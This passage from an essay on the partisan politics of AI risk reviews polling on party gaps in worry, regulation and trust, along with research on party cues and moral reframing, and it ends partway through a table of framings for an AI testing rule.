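Early survey evidence on AI did not fit the usual cultural pattern. For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2022), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. They adapted Kahan's questions on individualism and egalitarianism, and added measures of risk aversion and general distrust of technology.

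The four values helped predict attitudes. A statistical model explained 8% of the variation in support for government regulation of AI, and 20% once the values' direct effects were added. Individualists tended to favor the use of AI, as they do other technologies, but so did egalitarians, who are usually more skeptical of new technologies. The researchers suggested that egalitarians may have hoped automated decisions would weaken unfair hierarchies.

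Conservatives were less supportive than liberals of both using AI and having the government regulate it. Someone seeking their support for a testing law in 2021 might have found it easy to convince them of the dangers but hard to win them over to the law. However, conservatives were more supportive than liberals of using AI for predictive policing and autonomous weapons.

These are correlations from one survey, and public experience of AI has changed greatly since. They do show that a technology's place in the culture wars isn't fixed in advance. A campaigner in 2021 who expected egalitarians to respond to AI risk as they do to the risks of climate change or nuclear power would have been wrong.

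### Changing the remedy

If people reject a warning because of what it seems to demand of them, they might accept it more easily when it comes with a different remedy. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues tested this with 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England in *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (2015). Geoengineering is deliberate, large-scale intervention in the environment to offset climate change, such as by reflecting sunlight back into space.

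Participants first read one of three news stories. In one, scientists called for tighter limits on carbon emissions. In another, scientists called for investment in geoengineering. The third was about who pays for traffic lights near new buildings. Everyone then read the same article, which said that the effects of carbon emissions would last longer than scientists had thought, and judged whether the study it described was sound.

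People with opposing outlooks disagreed less about the study after reading about geoengineering. Participants who read about geoengineering were also slightly more concerned about climate change than those who read about traffic lights, although some critics of geoengineering had feared that hearing about a technical fix would make people complacent.

In *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?* (2015), Andy Skuce argued that the story misrepresented mainstream science. The published abstract describes geoengineering as a supplement to emission cuts. In the story, however, scientists called it a more effective alternative to even stricter limits, according to an earlier draft, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues' *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*. People may have found the warning easier to accept partly because the story was more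 convenient than the truth.

The experiment also changed the proposal itself, which is a much bigger change than putting it in different moral terms. A group that warned about AI and proposed more government spending on defensive technology might win over people who dislike regulation, but their support would be of limited use if the group wants a law on outside testing.

### Different beliefs without loyalty

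People can also read the same evidence differently for reasons other than protecting an identity. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised this objection to studies like Kahan's. A person who already has good reason to think that gun bans reduce crime should be suspicious of a table that seems to show the opposite, just as a chemist would recheck an experiment that seemed to break a law of physics. James Druckman and Mary McGrath similarly argued that people who want accurate beliefs about climate change can come to hold different views because they trust different sources.

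Bayes' rule shows how. It says that new evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if true ÷ probability of the evidence if false)

Suppose Ann and Bob both think there is a 50% chance that a new AI model is dangerous (odds of 1 to 1). Scientists then warn that it is dangerous. Ann believes they would give this warning 80% of the time if the model were dangerous and 20% of the time if it were safe, so her odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. Bob believes they would give it 90% of the time in either case, so his estimate stays at 50%. Their estimates now differ by 30 percentage points, even though neither of them was defending a group.

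Bob's low opinion of the scientists may have come from his political friends, so identity could still have played a part earlier. But a warning that doesn't threaten his group might persuade him if he is defending it, while if he simply thinks these scientists always raise false alarms, he needs better evidence or a source with a better record.

The geoengineering result fits both accounts. Individualists may have felt less threatened by a technical remedy. They may also have reasoned that scientists who propose engineering projects as well as restrictions on business are less likely to be exaggerating the problem for political reasons.

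Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the effects of political identity and prior beliefs by accounting for what participants already believed about each policy. The advantage from a politically welcome answer fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. This favors identity as the explanation, but a survey question measures prior beliefs only roughly, and some of the apparent effect of party loyalty may come from beliefs the question missed.

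A better experiment would vary the social pressure to agree with one's party while keeping the information the same. Researchers could show everyone the same evidence about an unfamiliar test for deceptive AI models and tell everyone where each party stood on it. They would then tell a random half of participants that fellow party members would see their answers. An audience provides no information about whether the test works, so people who cared only about accuracy should judge the evidence the same way with or without one. If the parties' answers differed more with an audience, group identity would be influencing them. A private follow-up question, with a cash prize for accuracy, could show whether people had changed their minds or had only given the answers their party expected.

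### Following the leaders

Party leaders can produce partisan sorting even when nobody feels threatened. A *party cue* is information about where a party or its leaders stand that people use to form their own views. When leaders take opposite sides on an AI bill, their supporters learn which side is theirs and many adopt it. This can be a sensible shortcut for people who have no time to read the bill, since those who usually agree with a party on taxes and schools may reasonably expect to agree with it on AI.

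In a 2003 study, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked liberal and conservative students to judge a welfare policy that was either generous or strict. When no party was named, liberals preferred the generous policy and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told them which party supported the policy, they followed their own party almost regardless of what the policy offered. Knowing the party's position even changed how they understood the policy's facts and moral meaning, yet they denied that it had influenced them.

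That last finding is a problem for tailoring. A campaign may describe a testing law as a way to protect families, but if a party's leaders call it an attack on American industry, their supporters may come to see it that way instead. President Trump has already offered Republicans an interpretation of this kind by arguing that slowing AI would help China.

Voters following an AI bill over several months may miss a cue or hear several that conflict, unlike students judging a welfare policy in a laboratory.

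Conflicting cues may even reduce disagreement. In another of the nanotechnology experiments that Kahan and Rejeski describe, participants read arguments from invented policy experts whose cultural values they could guess. They tended to side with the expert who seemed to share their values, whichever position that expert took. But when participants saw experts with values like their own on both sides, the views of people with different outlooks moved closer together. Cross-party endorsements of AI rules rely on a similar effect, although an invented expert is a much weaker cue than a president.

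### What this means for tailored messages

If threats to identity cause most of the division, a new frame should help most among people whom the usual warning offends and narrow the gap between the parties. If distrust of sources causes most of it, new wording should do little until the messenger or the evidence improves. If party cues cause most of it, wording should matter much less than what party leaders say about the issue.

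An experiment could test frames and cues together by randomly assigning Republicans to one of four groups: a tailored warning, a statement of opposition from Republican leaders, both, or neither. Suppose the warning alone raised support for a testing law by 6 points and the leaders' opposition alone lowered it by 15. If the two effects added up, support would be 9 points lower among people who saw both than among those who saw neither. The warning would still be worth sending, but it could not stop the parties from moving apart. If support among people who saw both fell by the full 15 points, the cue would have cancelled the warning's effect, and a campaign would have to persuade people before their leaders took a side.

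## How far opinion on AI has split by party

A campaign that hopes to reach people before their party's leaders take a side needs to know whether opinion on AI has already split by party. Polls seem to disagree, mostly because "opinion on AI" covers at least four attitudes: whether people worry about AI, want rules for it, trust whoever would write the rules, and like the companies that build it. People who agree on one of these may disagree on another. For example, a Republican and a Democrat may both want strict rules, but the Republican may trust the Trump administration to write them while the Democrat expects it to write them badly.

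The table shows party gaps on all four. Its figures come from Pew and AP-NORC polls; YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026); *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, a left-leaning polling project; and *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters. A positive gap means Democrats were more worried, more supportive of rules or less trusting than Republicans.

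| Attitude | Answer | Source | Date | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | "More concerned than excited" about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center | 2023 | 59% | 46% | −13 |
| Worry | Same | Pew Research Center | June 2025 | 50% | 51% | +1 |
| Worry | AI is developing "too fast" | Labow | Sept 2026 | 54% | 76% | +22 |
| Worry | AI risks are "very serious" | YouGov | Sept 2026 | 29% | 53% | +24 |
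| Rules | Want more regulation of AI | Navigator Research | Oct 2026 | 61% | 74% | +13 |
| Rules | Put safety before innovation | *Trump and AI* | Sept 2026 | 73% | 80% | +7 |
| Trust | "Not too much or no confidence" in the US government to regulate AI effectively | Pew Research Center | 2024 | 70% | 54% | −16 |
| Trust | Same | Pew Research Center | Feb 2026 | 61% | 74% | +13 |
| Companies | "Not too much or no confidence" in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Pew Research Center | 2024 | 60% | 59% | −1 |
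| Companies | Same | Pew Research Center | Feb 2026 | 53% | 65% | +12 |

Three of these questions appear twice, and on all three Democrats became warier relative to Republicans. The gap between the parties shifted by 14 points on general concern, 13 on confidence in companies and 29 on confidence in the government as regulator, about twice as much as on either of the other two.

### Democrats have become the more worried party

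Republicans used to worry more about AI than Democrats did. In 2021, 31% of Democrats told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 37% of all adults, so the Republican figure was probably in the 40s. By June 2025, the two parties were equally concerned. They may have been settling into agreement, or Democrats may have been on their way to becoming the more worried party.

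The polls from September 2026 point to the second explanation, though they asked different questions. The best evidence on catastrophic AI risk comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In 2023, conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to be concerned that AI would end humanity (45% to 42%). By September 2026, liberals were far more likely to be concerned (61% to 44%). These figures compare people by ideology, which overlaps heavily but not completely with party.

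Conservatives' views on extinction hardly changed, so the gap opened because liberals became more afraid. This is better news for campaigners than it might look, because they have not lost a conservative audience they once had on this issue. Pew found that Republicans became less worried about AI in daily life between 2023 and 2025, but someone can get used to chatbots at the office and still fear what a much more powerful system might do.

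How wide the gap looks also depends on the question. YouGov's 24-point gap counts only people who called the risks "very serious", and it could be much smaller if it included milder answers. When Navigator Research asked people whether they were more anxious or more hopeful about AI, 46% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were more anxious, a 12-point gap. In the AP-NORC poll, the parties were far apart on the speed of AI development but close on how much priority to give to promoting innovation and to human control.

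### Most people in both parties want rules

Navigator Research found that two-thirds of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026, up six points from the previous December. Only 12% wanted less. Even among people who said they loved AI, 57% wanted more.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports even broader support for a specific rule. Eighty-six percent of adults wanted companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed AI development. A majority that large limits how far the parties can differ. Even if Republicans made up only 30% of adults and everyone who withheld support was a Republican, 53% of Republicans would be in favor.

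Agreement between the parties might shrink when a question mentions a rival country. In a Politico poll described in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), Trump's voters were especially likely to care about keeping a lead over other countries. People who want "more regulation" may also have very different laws in mind. But a campaigner for a testing law does not start with one party against the idea, as a campaigner for a carbon tax would.

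### Trust depends on who holds the White House

In 2024, under a Democratic president, Republicans had less confidence than Democrats in the government's ability to regulate AI. By March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, this had reversed. A Pew Research Center survey that month, which worded the question slightly differently, found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were 33% and 54%, so more Democrats trusted the EU than the United States.

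Such a quick reversal suggests people were judging the president rather than the regulators. If so, the gap should reverse again when a Democrat wins the White House, and a group that wants lasting support for a law might do better to emphasize a body the president doesn't control. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% included independent experts from outside government and the industry, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies.

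Neither party has clearly won the public's trust on AI, and the polls on this conflict:

- Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll in mid-September.
- A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage.
- Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put Democrats ahead by 42% to 29% at the end of the month.
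- The AP-NORC poll, from almost the same days, had 23% trusting Democrats more, 21% trusting Republicans more and 39% trusting neither.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the answer options the polls offered. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when voters volunteered it, so voters without an opinion on AI policy may have named the party they generally preferred. Democrats' 13-point lead on AI in that poll was close to their 12-point lead in the race for the House. General party preference doesn't explain the Times/Siena result, since Rothschild called AI the only bright spot for Republicans in a poll that otherwise went badly for them. The AP-NORC figures are the most informative because they separate people who trust a party from people who trust neither. Ortutay and Sanders reported that only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would handle AI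 better.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

Opinion of some AI companies has also split by party. The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of the most visible brands in America. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and Axios reported that the gap had grown to 12 points by May 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. In the 2026 poll, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a gap of 1 point and ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th.

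Axios suggested that Democrats' growing distrust partly reflects young people's fears about entry-level jobs. Those fears can't easily explain why opinion of the two companies differs, since Claude might replace a junior programmer just as ChatGPT might. Each company's relationship with the president is a more likely reason. Anthropic angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that refusal may have won over some Democrats and put off some Republicans.

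Another explanation is that people who know little about a company have less reason to feel strongly about it, whatever their party. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44% of adults used ChatGPT in February 2026 and only 6% used Claude.

Republicans have warmed to the industry only by comparison, and more than half of them still had little or no confidence in AI companies in February. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll in which voters in both parties wanted the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide the future of AI. The poll was for an organization launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against, so its wording may have encouraged that answer. A campaign that attacks AI companies could still appeal to many Republicans, but it would have to choose carefully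 which company to attack.

### Did Trump's remarks move Republicans?

Trump gave Republicans several cues about AI in the autumn of 2026. The Associated Press reported that on September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". According to Reuters, he told reporters in early November that he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on November 19 he told foreign leaders his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

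If party cues are as powerful as they appeared to be in Geoffrey Cohen's welfare experiment, Republicans should have become less worried about extinction after the first remark and more open to rules after the second. To test this, a pollster would need to have asked the same question shortly before and shortly after each remark, and to have reported the results by party.

The available comparisons don't establish whether the parties have moved apart on AI. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in late September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% said it would, little changed from March, but that national total could stay the same if Republicans had become calmer and Democrats more worried. Navigator's six-point rise in support for regulation is also a national figure. The party gap on the pace of AI was much wider in AP-NORC's September poll than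 in YouGov's June poll, as we would expect from a strong cue, but the two polls aren't closely comparable. All these polls ended before November, so they don't measure any response to the talk of guardrails.

Heads of AI companies were also calling for a slowdown in September, and Quinnipiac's pollsters mentioned recent warnings about rogue AI agents. Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 11% in August to 16% in September and 21% in October. Trump's remark may have drawn attention to the issue, or he may have made it because people were already talking about AI.

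Researchers could partly allow for such events by comparing the changes in the two parties:

difference in changes = (Republicans after − Republicans before) − (Democrats after − Democrats before)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that concern about extinction fell from 50% to 44% among Republicans and rose from 60% to 62% among Democrats. The Republican change minus the Democratic change would be −8 points. Subtracting cancels out the effect of any news that moved both parties equally. But Democrats may have become more worried because Trump called the danger a hoax, in which case the −8 would include his effect on both parties. With 400 respondents from each party in each poll, the margin of error would be about 10 points, so the −8 could also be due to chance.

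The most useful evidence may be *Trump and AI*, a poll taken in the two days after the "hoax" remark. It found that 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy, and 42% weren't sure. Asked what Trump cared about most in AI, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% didn't know. Republicans didn't agree on where he stood, which would have made it hard to follow him. The poll doesn't show that a clearer and more consistent message would fail.

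### Differences in jobs and education

Some party gaps have little to do with politics. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) used Gallup surveys of 17,369 workers to compare how often Democrats and Republicans used AI at work. They counted independents under the party each had most recently named and left out people who had never named one. In the second quarter of 2024, 13.2% of Democrats and 9.6% of Republicans used AI at least weekly. By the end of 2025, those shares had risen to 27.8% and 22.5%.

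Education explains much of the difference. Fifty-seven percent of the Democrats' responses came from people with a college degree, compared with 30% of the Republicans' responses, and college graduates use AI more. The party gap in AI use disappeared once Bloom and Makridis accounted for education, industry and occupation.

Differences in AI use do not seem to explain the growing gap in worry. If anything, they would make Democrats the calmer party. Navigator Research found that frequent users were more hopeful than anxious (40% to 26%), while people who rarely or never used AI were far more anxious than hopeful (58% to 11%).

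Fear of losing a job doesn't divide the parties much either. In Bloom and Makridis's data, 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought technology or AI was likely to eliminate their job within five years. Axios reported a larger gap on a broader question, with 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expecting AI to harm their career opportunities and wages.

### Objections that safety would not answer

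An issue is more likely to become a badge of identity when people treat it as a matter of right and wrong, and some already treat AI this way. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analyzed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found about as much moral language around AI as around genetically modified foods and vaccines. It then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% opposed these uses outright, and most of those opponents said they would not change their minds even if the consequences were good. Psychologists call this *consequence insensitivity* and treat it as a sign of moral conviction.

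The same people tended to object to AI across different uses, which suggests that they hold a general moral attitude toward AI rather than judging each tool separately. This attitude also predicted behavior. The researchers contacted one group of participants again after 75 days and another after 573 days, and gave them a task that AI would help with. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moral opposition used AI 42% less.

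Answers to a hypothetical question deserve some caution, because people told to imagine that AI is safe may not believe it. The study also concerned people who object to using AI. They are a different group from people who fear catastrophic AI risk, many of whom use chatbots every day. A campaign for a testing law could recruit moral opponents as allies, but they would still object to AI that passed the tests. If moral opposition became concentrated in one party, it could make the other party see any warning about AI as hostility to the technology. The published summary of the studies does not report whether moral opposition has become concentrated in this way.

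### Outside the United States

Left and right may divide differently over AI in other countries. In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, the segment that most favored regulation was socially progressive. In Diffusion's British survey, the contrast between Alarmed Populists and Market Optimists suggests a divide between populists and believers in markets more than between left and right. But these segments are not political parties. Pollsters could test whether the American pattern of trust holds elsewhere. If people mostly judge a regulator by who is in power, supporters of a governing party in Britain or Germany should trust its AI rules more than its opponents do, whether the party is on the left or the right.

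### What has sorted so far

Trust in the government to regulate AI now splits by party, depending on which party holds the presidency. Opinion of OpenAI and several other technology companies is becoming more partisan, and so is strong worry about AI. Support for rules has split much less, and majorities of both parties still want them. A campaigner who asks Republicans to support safety tests is therefore asking for something most of them already favor, whereas the parties already disagree about whether AI is moving too fast.

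The climate precedent suggests that agreement between the parties on AI may not last. Majorities of both parties agreed on the cause of global warming in 2001, as they do now on whether AI is developing too fast, but the 22-point gap on AI is already slightly wider than the climate gap was then.

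## Arguing in the other side's moral terms

Some psychologists think conservatives turned away from warnings about climate change partly because the warnings relied on moral arguments that appealed mainly to liberals. If so, people who warn about AI could avoid the same mistake by arguing in conservatives' moral terms too.

*Moral reframing* means arguing for a position in the moral terms of people who tend to oppose it. *Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates* (Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer, 2023) describes two early examples. Conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that gay Americans were proud and patriotic than after reading an argument about equality. Liberals supported military spending more after reading that the military helps disadvantaged people escape poverty than after reading about patriotism.

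### Moral foundations theory

Moral reframing draws on *moral foundations theory*, which Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists developed to explain why people disagree about right and wrong. According to the theory, moral judgments are mostly quick intuitions that evolution supplied and culture then shaped. It names at least five kinds of moral concern:

- *Care* is concern for people who are suffering or in danger.
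- *Fairness* is concern for justice and equal treatment.
- *Loyalty* is devotion to one's group and willingness to make sacrifices for it.
- *Authority* is respect for tradition, rank and legitimate leaders.
- *Sanctity*, also called purity, is the wish to keep bodies and sacred things from contamination. People who see a violation of it often feel disgust.

Researchers call care and fairness the *individualizing* foundations because they protect individuals, and they call loyalty, authority and sanctity the *binding* foundations because they hold groups together. In American surveys, liberals tend to score higher than conservatives on the individualizing foundations and lower on the binding ones.

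Campaigners can easily misread that pattern, because conservatives can value loyalty much more than liberals do and still value care most. For example, with invented scores out of 6, the average liberal might score 5.2 on care and 3.0 on loyalty, while the average conservative scores 4.8 on care and 4.2 on loyalty. *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 3,455 people, in which most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion.

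The scores also depend on whom people have in mind when they answer. A conservative may value loyalty highly when thinking of soldiers and less when thinking of striking workers. In *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, Voelkel and Brandt varied the group named in the questions in two experiments with 958 people. They found partial support both for the view that liberals and conservatives have different moral foundations and for the rival view that people's answers reflect which political groups they belong to.

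Attachment to the country can matter as much as ideology. In three studies by Talaifar and Swann (2019), conservatives endorsed the binding foundations more than liberals did among people who felt weakly or moderately "fused" with the United States, but not among those who felt strongly fused. They cite President John F. Kennedy as a liberal who urged Americans to ask what they could do for their country. A message about loyalty might suit a deeply patriotic Democrat better than a Republican who feels little attachment to the country.

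### How reframing should work

A writer looks for a moral value that the audience holds strongly and links the policy to it. For a group of veterans who care most about loyalty to the country, the writer might argue that a company owes its fellow citizens a safety test before it releases a powerful AI model. If this works, a veteran who had thought of AI rules as the other side's cause sees that someone with his values can support them, and agreeing feels less like a betrayal.

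Any of these steps can fail. The writer may guess the wrong concern, or readers may miss the link. In *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?* (2023), Kim, Hammond and Milfont asked 96 Americans to match three environmental messages to descriptions of moral foundations. Only 64% to 70% chose the intended foundation for each message. Even a veteran who sees the link may follow his party's leaders if they oppose the rule. And some writers won't use the method because it troubles their sense of integrity, as Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla found in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*.

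### The founding experiments

Feinberg and Willer (2013), in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, first asked whether liberals and conservatives see the environment as a moral issue. They gave 187 people a description of a man's day. Liberals rated him less moral if he threw his plastic bottle in the garbage (3.59 on a six-point scale) than if he recycled it (4.54). Conservatives' ratings did not differ significantly between the two cases.

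They then looked at how people argue for protecting the environment. Coders rated 51 persuasive videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces for each of the five foundations, and care scored highest in both. In the videos it averaged 3.66 out of 6, compared with 2.21 for purity.

In their main experiment, Feinberg and Willer randomly assigned 308 people to read one of three texts. One described the harm people do to the environment and urged readers to care for it. Another described how contaminated the environment had become and urged readers to purify it. The third was a history of neckties. Liberals held more pro-environmental attitudes than conservatives after the care message, but this difference largely disappeared after the purity message because conservatives became more favorable. The purity message also disgusted conservatives more than the care message did, as the theory predicts.

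The two environmental messages differed in their pictures as well as their moral terms. The purity message showed smog over a city, a forest full of garbage and a person drinking contaminated water. The care message showed tree stumps, a barren coral reef and land cracked by drought. Dirty drinking water is a more personal threat than a dying reef, so conservatives may have responded to the harm shown as well as to the language of purity.

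Christopher Wolsko, Hector Ariceaga and Jesse Seiden tried all three binding foundations together in *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (2016). They told readers to take pride in the American tradition of civic duty by taking responsibility for the land, and paired such appeals with flags and bald eagles. This message narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives in climate attitudes, intentions to conserve and donations to protect the environment, compared with a message about care and fairness. Conservatives shifted their views while liberals did not noticeably change, according to OSU-Cascades' *Framing discourse around conservative values shifts climate change attitudes* (2016). Wolsko hoped for messages that included everyone's values, and did not conclude that campaigners should divide people by ideology.

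Moral language might also just entrench the views people already hold. Two online experiments in 2014, with 1,127 Americans in total, were designed to distinguish this effect from persuasion, which moves people toward a position they tend to oppose. Participants read political positions worded in terms of each moral foundation and wrote arguments for them. A comparison group gave their opinions before doing the task.

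The first experiment used only conservative positions. Authority wording made conservatives' views more conservative by 0.39 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread), and purity wording did so by 0.26. Care and fairness wording did not win over liberals, so the moral language entrenched existing opinions without persuading the other side.

The second experiment used liberal positions. Care and fairness wording made liberals more liberal but hardly changed conservatives' views. Loyalty, authority and purity wording each moved people in a liberal direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with no clear difference between liberals and conservatives. Part of this shift may have come from having people write arguments for a position, which is a much stronger treatment than having them read a leaflet. But writing can't explain all of it, because conservatives also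 wrote arguments after reading the care and fairness wording, and their views hardly changed.

For AI, strengthening the views people already hold may be more useful than changing them. Most Republicans already put safety before innovation, so a campaign for a testing law mainly needs to make that view firm enough that they keep it after a president calls the danger a hoax. The 2014 experiments, like most survey experiments, measured opinions too soon to show whether moral language does this.

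Two experiments by Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer, with 4,138 people in total, provide the best evidence that reframing can work. Participants read about an invented Democrat running for president in 2020 on a progressive economic platform. In one version he justified the platform by appealing to equality and social justice, and in another by appealing to patriotism, family and tradition. In the first experiment, conservatives' support for him was 13 points higher on a 100-point scale when he appealed to patriotism, family and tradition. In the second, which used a nationally representative sample, the difference was 10 points. Moderates also supported him more, and the small drops among liberals could be due to chance.

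The candidate was a Democrat in every version, so the opposing party's label did not cancel the frame's effect on conservatives. Conservatives who read the binding version also thought he shared more of their values, which fits the idea that reframing makes agreement feel less like betrayal. But the link between seeing shared values and supporting him is only a correlation, and people who already like a candidate may assume he shares their values. When Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer reduced the answers to support or no support, the binding version still did better overall, but they no longer found clear evidence that it worked better on conservatives than on liberals.

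### The failures

Wolsko's result has not held up well. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026), in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, ran a preregistered replication, publishing their plan before collecting data. In both studies, appeals to conservative values failed to bridge the divide between liberals and conservatives in environmental attitudes and intentions. Kim and colleagues also mention Crawford's unpublished preregistered replication from 2018, which failed to reproduce the key findings of one of Wolsko's experiments.

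In their own main experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 705 Americans either a moral message about loyalty, authority or purity, or a plain message with the same practical advice about recycling and driving less. None of the moral messages narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives in intentions to conserve or interest in learning more.

*Green and Good?* (2024) tested all five foundations separately with 715 Americans. The researchers used a questionnaire to measure each person's moral concerns, rather than assuming that conservatives valued purity or that liberals valued care. They then randomly assigned each person either a climate message based on one foundation or a short statement about climate change with no moral argument. Matching a message to a person's concerns did not increase support for climate policies.

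A mismatch did make messages seem less effective. People who didn't much value care rated the care message below the plain statement, and people who didn't much value loyalty rated the loyalty message below it too. Liberals also rated the loyalty message, a patriotic appeal about climate, as less effective than the plain one, while conservatives rated the two about equally.

Feinberg and Willer's finding has held up somewhat better. *Moral Framing Effects on Environmental Attitudes* (2025) partly replicated it with 699 Turkish speakers. A sanctity message made conservatives more favorable to the environment, while a care message had no significant effect on attitudes. Turkish conservatives may differ from American ones, so this is weak evidence about Republicans.

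### Why the results conflict

Small samples are part of the explanation. Many of these experiments recruited mostly liberals, so very few conservatives read each message.

| Experiment | Conservatives per message (approximate) | Did binding values win over conservatives? |
|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and Willer, main experiment | 14 | Yes |
| *Green and Good?* | 44 | No |
| Kim and colleagues | 54 | No |
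| Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer, first experiment | 240 | Yes |
| Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer, second experiment | 230 | Yes |

The figure for Feinberg and Willer is a rough estimate from the average and spread of their participants' ideology. Their analysis used every participant's position on the liberal-to-conservative scale, which helps, but a finding that depends on so few conservatives could easily be due to chance.

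Small samples also weaken the evidence from studies that failed to find an effect. A simple comparison of two groups of 50 conservatives would miss an effect of a third of a standard deviation more than half the time. Kim and colleagues also used the whole ideological scale, and calculated that they had an 87% chance of detecting an effect of the size they expected from earlier research. Their result is good evidence against a large effect, but they could have missed a small one.

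The messages may also have been too weak. Kim and colleagues used short texts that each relied on one foundation, as did *Green and Good?*, while Wolsko combined three and added flags and eagles. But Feinberg and Willer got their result with purity alone, and Wolsko's approach failed when Voit and colleagues repeated it.

American politics has changed as well. *Green and Good?* suggests that people may have already made up their minds about climate policy before its experiment. If reframing works only before opinions harden, campaigners should try it on AI soon. But this explanation is a little too convenient, since it can excuse any recent failure. It also doesn't fit well with the candidate experiments, which found large effects in a contest against Donald Trump. Perhaps this is because conservatives knew only what they had just read about the invented candidate, whereas they had heard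 about climate change for decades. Their familiarity with AI is probably somewhere in between.

Researchers may also often guess people's values wrongly. Reinero and colleagues compared messages based on each person's actual top value with messages based on a presumed one. Messages that matched the actual value modestly increased concern about climate change and support for policies across the political spectrum. Messages based on wrong guesses backfired among moderates and conservatives. If most conservatives put care first, a purity message aimed at conservatives will not match the top value of most of them.

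*Green and Good?* also measured people's own values and found no benefit from matching messages to them, so this explanation isn't settled either. However, Reinero and colleagues had nearly five times as many participants, and both studies found that mismatched messages can do harm. A campaign that knows voters' parties but not their values may therefore do better to argue from care with everyone than to guess at those values, especially since Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) found that the persuasiveness of climate messages varied little by party.

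### Reframing AI

In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, Castelo and Ward (2021) tried using moral reframing to make conservatives more willing to accept AI, rather than to make people concerned about its risks.

They started from the finding that conservatives trusted AI less. In a survey of 400 Americans, more socially conservative people were less comfortable with AI that drives cars or diagnoses diseases, and they saw more risk in both. A second survey asked 417 people about 27 tasks. Conservatives trusted AI less with serious tasks such as flying a plane, but not with minor ones such as recommending music. The differences were small, and both surveys predate ChatGPT. Democrats have since become the more worried party, so a campaign today would be addressing different attitudes.

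In Study 4, Castelo and Ward gave people either a purity argument for using AI in health care, that it would reduce the number of diseased and infected people, or a fairness argument, that it would give people more equal access to good care. They recruited 400 Americans and excluded 32 who finished too quickly.

| Group | Average support after fairness argument | Average support after purity argument |
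|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 7.90 | 7.07 |
| Conservatives | 6.51 | 6.76 |

The purity argument brought liberals and conservatives closer together, but mainly because liberals became less supportive. The quarter-point difference among conservatives could easily be due to chance. The narrower gap alone would look like a success, so anyone who hopes tailoring will keep AI from splitting the parties would also need to check how each group's support changed.

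Only about 54 conservatives took part in that comparison, so Castelo and Ward recruited 200 more for Study 5. This time the conservative argument combined purity, loyalty and tradition, including the claim that technological innovation was the American way. Average support was 6.23 after this argument and 6.26 after one based on care and fairness. Reframing also made no significant difference to how risky conservatives thought the technology was or how much they trusted it.

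These results suggest that conservative moral terms don't automatically persuade conservatives about AI. But neither study included a group that read no argument, so the two arguments may have raised support equally or not at all. Castelo and Ward also suggested that the same words might be more persuasive coming from a trusted conservative than from university researchers.

In an equivalent experiment on AI risk, researchers would first ask people which moral value mattered most to them. They would then randomly assign each person to read a plain description of a safety rule, a description of the same rule in one of five moral vocabularies, or nothing about AI. The researchers would measure concern about AI and support for the rule separately, because a message could raise one without the other.

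### One rule in five moral vocabularies

Suppose a rule requires independent testers to examine a powerful AI model before a company releases it, and bars the release if they find that the model could help kill large numbers of people or escape human control. The versions below illustrate how a writer might argue for this rule, but they have not been tested as messages.

| Foundation | Argument for the rule |
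|---|---|
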